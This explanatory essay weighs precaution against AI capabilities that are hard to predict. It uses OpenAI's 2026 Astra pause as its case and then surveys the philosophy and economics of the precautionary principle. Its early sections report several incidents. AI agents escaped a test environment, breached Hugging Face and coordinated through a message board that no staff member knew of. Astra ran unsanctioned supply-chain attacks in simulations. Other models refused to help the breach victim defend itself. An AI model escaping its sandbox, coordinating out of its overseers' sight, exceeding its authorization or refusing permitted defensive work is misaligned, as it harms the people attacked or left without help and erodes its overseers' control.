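# Erring on the side of caution with AI capabilities that are hard to predict

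## What it means to err on the side of caution

Erring on the side of caution means accepting more of one kind of mistake to make fewer of another. Developers and governments face this choice with artificial intelligence whenever they must decide whether to train a system, release it or describe how it works before anyone knows everything it can do. The cautious choice is to hold back, either temporarily or permanently. Holding back also has drawbacks, and most of the disagreement is about when they are worth accepting.

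OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faced this choice in the summer of 2026 over a model called Astra.

### The Astra decision

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. The term comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal policy that ties stronger protections to predefined levels of dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do either, but early test results were strong enough that the company could not rule it out. It therefore paused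 internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was already impatient with the delay. He wrote in a post, quoted in Fiegerman's *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* (2026), that keeping powerful models "to a chosen few" was not a good strategy and that the company needed only a little longer.

Eleven days later, on August 18, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, described the two-week pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any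 part of AI development over safety.

OpenAI's two-week pause was partly a precaution against harm that might never have come, because the company did not know what Astra could do. The pause also followed actual harm in July, when other OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Astra was not involved. OpenAI gave both developments as reasons for slowing down, and a spokesperson later attributed the delay in Astra's release first to the Hugging Face incident and then to extra time spent on safety, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*.

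OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28 and confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). In tests led by outside or in-house experts, Astra had combined unknown flaws to break out of a hardened browser and run commands on the underlying machine. It had also gone from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system. On September 3, 27 days after the first announcement, the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with limits. Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026) reported that the version for ordinary customers would refuse "advanced cybersecurity tasks". The strongest cyber functions went to a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

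### Two ways of being wrong

A capability here means something an AI system can do under some achievable conditions, whether or not anyone has yet seen it do so. The conditions matter because a model that fails a test may pass it with a better prompt or more computing time. OpenAI, for example, rated Astra on what it could do "with the right tools and access". Restraint means delaying, limiting or giving up training, release or publication because of possible harm.

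Someone who must choose between restraint and going ahead, without knowing whether the system is dangerous, can end up in any of four places.

| | The system is dangerous | The system is not dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | Warranted restraint: less harm, if the restraint works, at the price of the delay | False alarm: the price of the delay, with no harm averted |
| **Go ahead** | Missed danger: the harm happens, or only luck prevents it | Warranted release: the benefits arrive on time |

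A false alarm means holding back a system that would not have caused the feared harm. A missed danger means going ahead with a system that then causes that harm or could have caused it, as in a near miss.

The Hugging Face breach was a missed danger, and a fairly obvious one. According to OpenAI's own technical report, as summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had overlooked or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments.

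False alarms are harder to identify because, when a company waits and nothing bad happens, outsiders usually can't tell whether waiting prevented harm or there was no harm to prevent. The clearest examples are small ones. Forlini reported that when Hugging Face was trying to deal with the July attack, it asked Anthropic's models for help. They refused, apparently because requests from a defender under attack look much like requests from an attacker. This caution burdened the victim of a missed danger, and Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model instead.

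The rating behind the August pause has held up well. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, tested GPT-6 Astra on a simulated company network with no deliberately built way in (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the model, with its cyber safeguards switched off, succeeded in all 11 completed runs. A setup error had given it more access at the start than the testers intended, and no human defenders were watching the network. Even so, the result makes it hard to dismiss OpenAI's concern.

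But a real capability does not by itself make the pause warranted, because the table sorts decisions by harm. A model that could break into hardened systems might have sat in OpenAI's research clusters for a month without breaking into any. Existing protections might also have been enough on release. OpenAI stated, based on later testing, that the safeguards it then used in its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. No one can know what would have happened in August without the pause. The decision was probably reasonable given what the company knew, but that does not show that it averted a disaster.

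### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Writers on precaution use "risk" more narrowly than in everyday speech, where it often means anything that might go wrong. The narrower meaning is useful because the sensible response depends on exactly what information the decision-maker lacks.

Risk, in the narrow sense, means that the possible outcomes and their odds are both known, as with a fair die. Under uncertainty people can list the outcomes but have no agreed odds for them. The economist Frank Knight made this distinction famous in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), where true uncertainty is the possibility of outcomes whose probabilities nobody can measure. Ignorance goes further: there are outcomes that nobody has put on the list. Stirling, in *Inclusive deliberation and scientific expertise*, argued that the techniques of risk assessment, which weight each outcome by its probability,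 do not apply under uncertainty or ignorance at all, since some of the numbers or even the outcomes are missing. (Stirling's scheme also has a fourth box, ambiguity, for cases in which people disagree about what the outcomes mean or which of them count as harm.)

A single model can present both risk and uncertainty. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of tests that try to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber help, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That measured rate is the nearest thing in the episode to risk, but it applies only to OpenAI's test set, and a determined attacker will write prompts that are not in it. The question of August 7 was one of uncertainty, because OpenAI had named the feared outcome years before, in a policy it first published in 2023, but its tests could not yet settle whether Astra was capable of it.

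The best candidate for a case of ignorance is the Hugging Face affair. According to Forlini, OpenAI staff said at a security conference that the agents involved had worked together for months beforehand, leaving one another notes on a message board that no employee knew about. This may not have been ignorance in the strict sense, since people might have thought of the outcome but not been watching for it. Closer watching would help with that, but not with an outcome that nobody could have thought of. *Back to WHAT?*, a paper on research ethics during the Covid-19 pandemic, defines ignorance more loosely, as knowing some of the possible outcomes but not others. This definition suits AI better because anyone testing a new model is ordinarily in that position.

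A case can also move from one category to another. *Rethinking Disease Preparedness* makes this point about epidemics, which can look like a manageable risk at one moment and leave everyone uncertain at another. Uncertainty about Astra first fell and then rose. Between August 7 and September 1, further tests turned an open question into a confirmed rating. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, but on September 28, with the model already on sale, the AI Security Institute reported that in simulations it carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software or services the target depends on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

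A standard reply to Stirling is that people can always put a number on their doubts. A developer with no measured odds can still ask whether the chance of serious harm seems closer to one in ten or one in a million, and will act differently depending on the answer. This seems right, but it works better for uncertainty, where the possible events are known, than for ignorance, because people can hardly guess the odds of an event nobody has thought of.

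### Four kinds of restraint

"Holding back" covers several different acts, and an argument for one may not support another. OpenAI did all four of the following within a month.

Training is the earliest stage at which a developer can hold back, as in the two-week pause and the hold on the large run. Such delays are expensive (OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research"), but they are the only kind that protects against a model doing harm inside the laboratory. The Hugging Face breach happened during an internal evaluation, so postponing a product launch would not have stopped it. This is why the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during a Critical model's development even if the company has no plans to release it.

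While a developer delays releasing a finished model, only the developer has access to it. The developer can use the time to test the model and strengthen its refusals, but customers have to wait and the company earns nothing from the model.

A developer can instead release the model and restrict who may use it or which functions they may use. OpenAI does this through Daybreak, a programme for people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described two tiers, one offering a general model without some of its cyber guardrails and the other a specialised model for more advanced work on security flaws. This approach depends on telling defenders from attackers. It also matters who chooses the users, which was presumably part of Altman's complaint about a chosen few.

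The last kind of caution is withholding technical information. During testing, Astra discovered two previously unknown software flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI announced the number of flaws without describing them technically, and began notifying the software's maintainers. A company can reverse a decision to end a training pause or widen access, but it cannot take back a published method. Rivals and attackers could still learn from the announcement that a model can find such flaws.

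### The argument for restraint

The case for holding back can now be set out in full. It has five premises.

1. When someone has to decide about an AI system, the range of its capabilities is uncertain.
2. Wrongly going ahead costs more than wrongly waiting.
3. Waiting brings knowledge or protection that the decision-maker would otherwise lack.
4. Rivals do not cancel the gain by going ahead themselves.
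5. Information that a developer withholds stays withheld long enough to matter.

Conclusion: developers and governments that cannot yet tell whether a system is dangerous should hold back from training it, releasing it or describing it.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, came close to stating the first premise in August, when he told reporters that the company wanted to be extremely confident that it understood "the range of capabilities" of its models. The premise alone proves very little. A model with unknown abilities may turn out to be unexpectedly useful, and not knowing what it can do is no more a reason to fear it than to release it quickly.

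Which way to err depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose a missed danger would do a hundred times as much harm as a delay, and the delay would prevent it entirely. Then waiting is the better choice whenever the chance of danger is above one in a hundred. A developer who waits every time will raise many false alarms but still do less harm overall. Someone who thinks a delay would do about as much harm as the danger will want to be nearly sure of the danger before stopping anything. Much of the disagreement over AI and caution is about this ratio, which nobody has measured.

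That calculation assumed a delay would prevent the harm entirely, an assumption the third and fourth premises address. If a delay removes only a tenth of the expected harm, the break-even chance rises from one in a hundred to one in ten. A delay can fall short because the developer learns nothing from it or because a competitor releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime. Anthropic expressed a version of the worry about competitors when it dropped its own commitment to pause training, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

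The fifth premise matters only where restraint means keeping something secret, so a person could reject it and still favour slower training. How long a secret needs to be kept depends on what it is. The two flaws that Astra found need to stay secret until the maintainers have written fixes and users have installed them.

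## The precautionary principle and its critics

A precautionary principle is a rule for dealing with a possible harm that nobody has yet proved. Under some versions, lack of proof is no excuse for doing nothing, and under others it is itself a reason to act. Most come from environmental law and public health, where regulators had often waited for proof that came too late. *Precautionary Principles*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives asbestos as an example. By the time scientists had established that it causes lung disease, much of the damage could no longer be prevented.

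The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, from the 1992 United Nations conference on environment and development. It states that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty" must not be a reason to put off cost-effective steps against environmental degradation. This is a weak version of the principle because it rules out only one excuse. A government may still do nothing on the grounds that the measure costs too much or that the damage would be minor.

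A strong version of the precautionary principle requires action when serious harm is possible. The Wingspread Statement, written in 1998 by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, leans toward this version. It says that "precautionary measures should be taken" against threats to health or the environment even when the science of cause and effect is incomplete, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a critic, describes a strong principle more harshly, as requiring regulation whenever there is a possible risk, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost.

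### A model that passes every test

An invented case shows how much depends on the wording of the precautionary principle. A company has finished a model that passes every test for dangerous capabilities, but the training method has surprised the company twice before. Weeks after release, one earlier model turned out to translate languages that hardly appeared in its training data. Another was good at finding security flaws in software, a skill the company's tests had missed. Neither surprise did serious harm, but the company fears that the new model could help someone hack hospitals or power grids. It can release the model, test it for three more months, or shelve it. The volunteers who maintain some widely used software want the model soon because it finds bugs they miss.

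Under the weak version of the principle, the company cannot justify releasing the model by saying that nobody has shown it to be dangerous. The company may still release it for another reason, such as the good that the maintainers would do with it.

On the strong version, the company has to hold back, because serious harm is possible even when test results are good. How long it has to hold back depends on the standard of proof. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the developer has to show safety up to some threshold. Critics sometimes assume the standard is complete certainty, which would stop everything, but the encyclopedia calls this a misconception. The Wingspread Statement does not set a threshold, so it is hard to tell whether passing every test would be enough.

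### Trivial or impossible

Critics argue that the weak version of the precautionary principle is trivial, because no sensible person demands certainty before taking a precaution, and that the strong version forbids everything, including precautions.

In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), the philosopher Neil Manson illustrated the second charge with what he called the catastrophe principle, under which people should stop any activity that could lead to catastrophe, however small the chance. But almost anything could lead to catastrophe. Manson compared the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. A rival god who punishes that belief is also possible, so the two possibilities cancel out. In the invented case, a released model might help an attacker shut down a power grid, but a three-month delay might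 leave in place the flaw that another attacker uses to do it. The catastrophe principle therefore forbids both the release and the delay.

Real decisions carry risks on every side, and many of these are ordinary and well documented, so Sunstein's objection does not depend on far-fetched scenarios. A rule against running any such risk forbids regulating, not regulating, and everything in between. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they tend to focus on one danger at a time.

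Defenders have a fairly good answer to the charge of triviality: people really did use uncertainty as an excuse. In many of the historical cases there was some evidence of harm, and opponents of regulation argued that nobody had proved the link beyond doubt. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, adds that even the weak version excludes decision rules that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. Suppose the company's policy is to delay a model only if the estimated chance of disaster is above one in a thousand. If nobody can produce an estimate, the policy never leads to a delay, so the weak principle rules it out.

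The economist Alan Randall replied to Sunstein that the objection assumes, without saying so, that any risk at all triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and of not acting are usually about equal. Most wordings of the principle mention only serious harm. Steel also reviewed cases that critics had cited as excessive caution, and found that governments had often not regulated at all, or had taken a mild and easily reversed step, such as requiring a warning label on products containing saccharin. These cases are useful evidence about chemicals and food, but they do not show that delaying an AI model would be as small a burden as requiring a label.

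### Steel's three-part form

Steel proposes to repair the principle by treating it as a template with three blanks. The harm condition describes the damage to avoid, the knowledge condition sets how much evidence of that damage is enough, and the recommended precaution is what to do when both conditions hold. Each way of filling in the blanks gives a different version, such as "If it is possible that an activity will do irreversible harm, ban it." A milder version would require some scientific evidence of the harm, and its precaution would only be to find a substitute where possible.

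Proportionality, the idea that the precaution should match the threat, stops people from filling in the blanks however they like. Steel divides it into two tests. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against that precaution. Efficiency means that, among the precautions that pass the consistency test, the cheaper is better. In Steel's climate change example, warming could be catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severely. An effective carbon tax would cost an estimated 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050, which is not a catastrophe, so a version aimed at catastrophes supports the tax without also forbidding it. Steel's example of a precaution that fails the test is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. If no version can consistently recommend a pre-emptive war, the principle cannot justify one.

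Steel builds a version of the precautionary principle by first choosing a safety target and then looking for the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent answers. The company's target might be that none of its models helps anyone cut off power or medical care to large numbers of people. Mere possibility fails as a standard, because the delay could also lead to that harm. The company could instead require a precedent or an experiment. The earlier model that unexpectedly found security flaws is a precedent of sorts for the danger of release, but nothing comparable suggests that three months without the new model would bring down a grid, so the delay passes the consistency test. However, if the company can give the model to the maintainers alone while testing continues, and this protects the public just as well, that is the less burdensome precaution and the one to choose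 under Steel's version.

This answer would change if attackers were already using flaws that only the new model could find. The evidence would then count against the delay too, and the company would have to look for another version.

Manson was not satisfied with Steel's book. In his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he asked what makes something a health catastrophe or an economic one, and how anyone is supposed to compare the two. He also complained of double counting, because Steel wants caution in the science as well as in the decision. Cautious scientists would hand their findings to cautious regulators, who would then apply a cautious rule. Something similar could happen inside an AI company if testers round a doubtful result up to "dangerous" and managers, not knowing this, add their own safety margin.

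A consistency test is also limited when people apply it to one decision at a time. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has pointed out that decisions that are each cautious can add up to an incautious result. When Anthropic's models refused to help Hugging Face during the July attack, each refusal looked cautious by itself, but together they left the victim with less help. The invented company could make a similar mistake if it put every new model through three more months of tests and its testers then had no time to watch the models already in use.

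### Gardiner's core principle

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner looked for a narrow set of cases in which a very cautious rule, maximin, is plainly reasonable. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which requires no probabilities. It is hard to defend as a general rule. For example, if one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5, maximin selects the first, even when the 5 would almost never happen.

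Gardiner, borrowing from the political philosopher John Rawls, therefore limited maximin to cases that meet four conditions:

- **The odds are unknown, or any estimate of them is very unreliable.** This is true of the invented company, since two surprises do not give it a usable rate.
- **The people deciding care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.** This could be true if the new model were only a slightly better chatbot. The maintainers, though, care a great deal about getting it.
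- **The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.** An attack that closes hospitals would count.
- **The outcomes under consideration are realistic.** This is the hardest to judge for a model that has passed its tests.

Under Gardiner's principle, the slightly better chatbot should be delayed if the harm is realistic. The model that the maintainers are waiting for doesn't meet the principle's conditions, so the principle supports neither delaying nor releasing it.

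Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance, where most people already accept the reasoning. Steel thinks the approach is weak because its conditions make the decision so easy that several rival rules lead to the same choice, and because it doesn't help with the hard trade-offs that most real policy involves.

In Steel's summary of the conditions, the precaution must also be certain to prevent the catastrophe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy works through an example of Hansson's that shows why this matters. A lake seems to be dying and nobody knows why. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would do some harm to animals that drink the water. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5.

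| | The treatment would save the lake | The lake will recover anyway | The lake will die anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Add iron acetate** | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| **Do nothing** | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because the worst outcome is then −12, compared with −17 if iron acetate is added. A rival rule, minimax regret, favours the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. Adding iron acetate could fall short by at most 5 and doing nothing by 7, so this rule favours the treatment. Hansson sides with maximin as the more precautionary rule.

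The AI company would be in the same position if thieves might already have copied its model. The worst outcome of waiting would then be the disaster plus the losses from the delay, which is slightly worse than the disaster alone, so maximin would favour releasing the model at once. This strange result for a precautionary rule suggests that people should rely on maximin only when they are confident the precaution will work.

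### Which possibilities are realistic

Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, observes that nearly everyone in the debate accepts Gardiner's last condition in some form. A merely imagined disaster does not justify precautions. Hopster also accepts that the worse the harm, the less evidence people should need before acting, but only after the threat has passed a minimum test of plausibility. Otherwise, anyone could justify any ban by imagining a big enough disaster. Hopster thinks fears about the health effects of 5G phone networks fail this test. Critics of technologies that would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight would first need good grounds for taking the danger seriously. Even limited evidence of catastrophic side effects would then be enough to hold the technology back.

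Hopster's signs that a possibility is real come from climate science. They include a good understanding of the mechanism, independent lines of evidence, expert agreement, a system in which surprises are to be expected, and historical precedents. The invented company has the last two, so it should probably take seriously the idea that its model can do something the tests missed. That doesn't mean the missed ability is dangerous. Unexpected skill at translation is not a precedent for an attack on a hospital, though unexpected skill at finding security flaws comes closer, since attackers use such flaws to break in. Neither surprise supports a fear that the model could design a new virus, and on Hopster's test the company would need other evidence before acting on that fear.

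The philosophers Adam Carter and Martin Peterson asked whether weak evidence for a danger should make people more careful or less. Hopster argues that the answer depends on whether the feared outcome is fixed. Suppose scientists' worst case for the North Sea this century is a rise of one metre. Doubts about their models are a reason to consider a rise of two metres, and so to be more careful. But once people have settled on a worst realistic outcome that accounts for those doubts, weaker evidence for that outcome makes it less credible. For the company, doubts about its tests are a reason to consider a wider range of abilities, while doubts about a particular report of danger are a reason to give that report less weight.

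Hopster also thinks the remedy should fit the kind of uncertainty. More research makes sense when the findings are preliminary, but it helps much less when the system itself is hard to predict. So three more months of testing are a good precaution if the earlier surprises came from careless tests. If the training method produces abilities that nobody can foresee, the company might do better to limit who can use the model.

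A plausibility test alone does not answer Sunstein's objection, because a precaution can also carry realistic dangers. Steel makes this point about any fixed threshold of evidence. If the evidence that the precaution would cause harm also meets the threshold, the principle again supports both taking the precaution and not taking it. The company would also need something like Steel's consistency test.

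### Peterson's proof

Peterson made a more formal attack in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). He argued against the principle as a rule for choosing between acts, but left open that it might guide what people believe. The more powerful of his two proofs has four premises, in which "fatal" means only that an outcome is worse than some cut-off.

1. **Precaution.** If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, the other act is better, provided that the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
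2. **The Archimedean condition.** If a good outcome becomes less likely and a merely decent one more likely, some non-negligible drop in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
3. **Dominance.** If one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, the other is not preferable.
4. **Total order.** People can rank all the acts, and the ranking does not go round in a circle.

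Peterson proved that the four cannot all be true. Since he found the other three reasonable, he concluded that precaution has to go.

Numbers make the clash easier to see, although Peterson's proof uses only comparisons of likelihood. In one gamble, the four results +10, +5, −5 and −10 are equally likely, and only −10 is fatal. Moving ten percentage points of probability from +10 to +5 makes the gamble worse by half a point on average, and moving ten points from −10 to −5 makes it better by the same amount. Someone who accepts this as an even trade will regard the old and new gambles as equally good. But the chance of the fatal result has dropped from 25% to 15%, and if that drop is large enough, the precaution premise implies that the new gamble is strictly better, which contradicts the judgment that the two are equally good.

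Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepts the logic of Peterson's argument but rejects its premises. One objection is to the argument's scope. Peterson's way of comparing acts requires a list of everything that could happen, but many writers think the principle matters most when no such list exists. For example, nobody had listed damage to the ozone layer among the possible effects of chlorofluorocarbons, which were once common in refrigerators.

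Boyer-Kassem also objects that the Archimedean condition, which Peterson introduced for this proof, begs the question. The condition assumes that ordinary benefits can make up for fatal outcomes, but the point of calling an outcome fatal is that they cannot.

The remaining reply is a counterexample to the precaution premise, which in Peterson's formal version compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. In Boyer-Kassem's example, a leaking nuclear plant can be repaired in two ways. To put numbers on this, suppose the first method kills the repair team in one scenario with a 10% chance, while the second kills it in five separate scenarios with a 4% chance each. The second method is twice as likely to kill the team, yet Peterson's premise favours it because 4% is less than 10%, and no supporter of precaution would agree.

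Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, rebuilt the proof to meet most of these objections. The new version does without dominance and total order, and it allows for outcomes that nobody can rank against each other. It also compares the total likelihood of a catastrophe under each act, so the leaking plant is no longer a counterexample. In place of the Archimedean condition, Stewart assumes only that there is at least one pair of options in which the one sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is still acceptable. That is enough for a contradiction. (On unknown outcomes Stewart gives less ground, and doubts that the principle has any interesting use when people cannot specify the outcomes at least provisionally.)

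The remaining dispute is simpler than the original proof. The hypothetical company cannot consistently hold both that it must always choose an option with a sufficiently lower chance of disaster and that the benefit to the maintainers could ever justify a sufficiently higher chance of disaster. A strict believer in precaution can reject the second claim and stay consistent, but most people would probably rather reject the first.

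Stewart suggests a rule with two steps. The first is to keep only the options that are best, on average, under at least one reasonable estimate of the probabilities. The second is to choose, from those, the option that does best under its least favourable estimate. Suppose a disaster would be a hundred times as bad as delaying a model's release, the delay would certainly prevent it, and reasonable estimates of the chance of disaster run from 0.1% to 5%. If the harm from delay is 1, the average harm from release is between 0.1 and 5, depending on the estimate. The harm from shelving the model for good is, say, 20. The first step rules out shelving, which is not best under any estimate, and keeps release and delay. The second step selects delay, because its harm is 1 under every estimate, while the harm from release could average as much as 5. If every reasonable estimate were below 1%, only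 release would survive the first step, so the rule would select it.

### Two reasons to dwell on the worst case

Stewart's second step makes a difference only because the estimates vary. This reflects ambiguity aversion, one of two foundations for worst-case reasoning that Lara Buchak separates in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023). People who are averse to ambiguity decide pessimistically when they lack precise probabilities, as if the true odds were bad. The other foundation is risk avoidance, giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when the odds are clear. Buchak thinks risk avoidance supports the precautionary principle better.

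Ambiguity aversion and risk aversion can lead to different choices once the odds are known. Suppose further study convinces everyone that the company's model has a 0.8% chance of causing the disaster. Releasing it now means an average loss of 0.8, less than the loss of 1 from delay, so people who were cautious only because of the ambiguity no longer have a reason to wait. Risk-averse people might still wait. Buchak (2019) uses a climate policy example in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* to describe someone who gives the worst 1% of outcomes 2.5% of the weight and the worst 5% about 12%. With the same weighting, releasing the model counts as a loss of about 2, so delay is better. The chance of disaster at which waiting becomes worthwhile falls from 1% to about 0.4%.

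Unlike maximin, this approach takes every outcome into account, so a large enough benefit can still outweigh a small chance of disaster. It is therefore not a precautionary principle in the strict sense, and Buchak points out that it is compatible with Peterson's conditions.

Buchak accepts that reasonable people differ in how much risk they will take for themselves, but argues that someone choosing for others, without knowing how much risk they would accept, should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. A driver with broken seat belts should ask the passengers before setting off, but does not need their permission to fix the belts first and arrive late. Buchak admits to not knowing why this asymmetry should exist.

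On this view, the hypothetical company has a reason to delay because it is choosing for strangers. But the people who rely on the maintainers' software are strangers too. If a hospital is as likely to be harmed by a bug the maintainers could have fixed as by an attack using the new model, Buchak's rule gives the company no reason to prefer one danger to the other.

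## When waiting is worth what it costs

Caution does not need a principle of its own. People who weigh each outcome by its probability, with no extra weight on the worst case, will sometimes hold back a model that is probably harmless. Whether they should depends on five quantities:

- **p** is the chance that the danger is real.
- **q** is the chance that waiting averts the harm, if the danger is real.
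- **L** is the loss if the harm happens.
- **B** is the benefit that people forgo for each month of delay.
- **T** is the length of the delay in months.

Waiting saves L only when the danger is real and the delay averts it, so the average saving is p × q × L. The delay costs B × T either way. It therefore pays when

p × q × L > B × T.

Suppose a month's delay forgoes 10 units of benefit, the disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, and waiting has an even chance of averting it. If p is the probability of disaster without the delay, waiting prevents 500 × p units of harm on average, which exceeds the lost benefit whenever p is above 2%. A developer who puts p at 3% should wait, even though the wait has only a 1.5% chance of averting a disaster.

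If people could repair nine tenths of the damage, L would fall to 100 and the break-even chance would rise to 20%. If waiting a month would do nothing to avert the harm, q is zero and the delay is not worthwhile, however likely or severe the harm is. Such a harm may still be a reason to cancel the model.

A developer who can choose how long to wait should decide each month whether to wait another. Suppose the first month raises q from zero to 0.5 and the second raises it only to 0.6. The second month adds a benefit of 100 × p and a further loss of 10, so it is worthwhile only if p is above 10%. If p is 5%, the developer should wait one month and then release the model.

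The rule also assumes that nothing goes wrong during the wait. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, drops that assumption in an economic model of an AI laboratory that pauses development to do safety research. The laboratory's existing AI model can still do harm during the pause. The net benefit of a month's pause is m × A − w, where m is roughly the share of future danger that a month of research removes, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the danger of running the existing model for another month. In Gan's example, development takes 18 months at full speed. Early on, a pause removes far more danger than it adds. From about month 16, it does more harm than good, because the existing model is already dangerous and little future danger is left for the research to reduce. The example's main numbers, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, come from the judgments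 of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, rather than from measurements.

### Keeping a choice open

Option value is the benefit of putting off an irreversible action until more is known. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* worked out the idea in 1974. Arrow and Fisher studied whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore.

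Suppose a government could dam a canyon. Building now brings 5 units of benefit in the first few years. After that, the dam is equally likely to be worth 20 more or 20 less than the canyon it destroyed, and by then people will know which. The long-run gains and losses cancel out on average, so building now has an expected value of 5. Never building is worth 0, so a planner who compares only these two choices will build.

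The planner can also wait and build only if the news is good. Waiting is worth 10, because it gives an even chance of gaining 20. This advantage disappears if nobody will learn anything in the meantime, because the planner would face the same even odds later and would have lost the first 5. It also disappears if engineers could remove the dam and restore the canyon for free, because building at once would then be worth 15, the early benefit of 5 plus the 10 from being able to respond to the news.

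Arrow and Fisher concluded that planners will develop too much if they use average values in their calculations and ignore the fact that they will learn more later. Henry reached a similar result for irreversible decisions in general. Both results hold even if the decision-maker is not averse to risk. The canyon example also fits the rule, with p = 0.5, q = 1, L = 20 and a total cost of delay of 5.

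The prospect of learning more does not always favour caution, though. If scientists will soon know how harmful something is, people can carry on for now and cut back later if the news is bad. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a good whose use may cause future damage, when scientists gradually learn how much. The prospect of better information has two opposite effects on how much people should use today. Being able to adapt later is a reason to use more now. But how much they can safely use later depends on what scientists find, and that uncertainty is a reason for prudent people to use less now.

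Under Gollier and colleagues' assumptions, the second effect is stronger only when prudence, a measure of how strongly people save against an uncertain future, is more than twice their aversion to risk. For one standard family of preferences, this requires relative risk aversion below one, and many estimates are higher. When it is above one, the prospect of learning is a reason to use more of the good today. Irreversibility is a reason to use less, since people who cannot undo what they have done have less room to adapt.

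In *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, Gollier and Treich (2003) looked for the conditions under which a precautionary principle is economically efficient. For AI, expecting to know more next year is a weak reason to delay a step that the developer can reverse then. It is a much stronger reason to delay publishing a model's trained parameters, because other people will keep their copies.

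### How fast to adopt a transformative technology

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to technologies such as generative AI. They model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to the technology's capability by then. A planner who cares only about average results decides which sectors should switch and when.

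The planner learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In the paper's main example, the planner starts with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 quiet years, that 20% chance has fallen to about 8%. A sector should switch to the technology once the extra output is worth more than the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. The least dangerous sectors switch first, and adoption typically starts slowly and then speeds up.

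Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output and that half the sectors using the new technology would be unable to stop using it. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption takes about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8% a year, adoption takes almost 60. Faster progress slows adoption because a disaster would do more damage, while the long-run benefits become so large that a few years' delay hardly reduces them. In sectors where the damage is smaller than the output from the new technology, faster progress is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

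These dates also depend on how good the new technology is at the start. In the example it is initially no better than the old one, so switching early gains almost nothing. If it were twice as good from the beginning, the same formula with 2.6% growth implies that about a quarter of the sectors would switch immediately and all of them within about 23 years. This change weakens the case for gradual adoption less than it weakens the figure of 40 years.

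### Dangers that show up only in use

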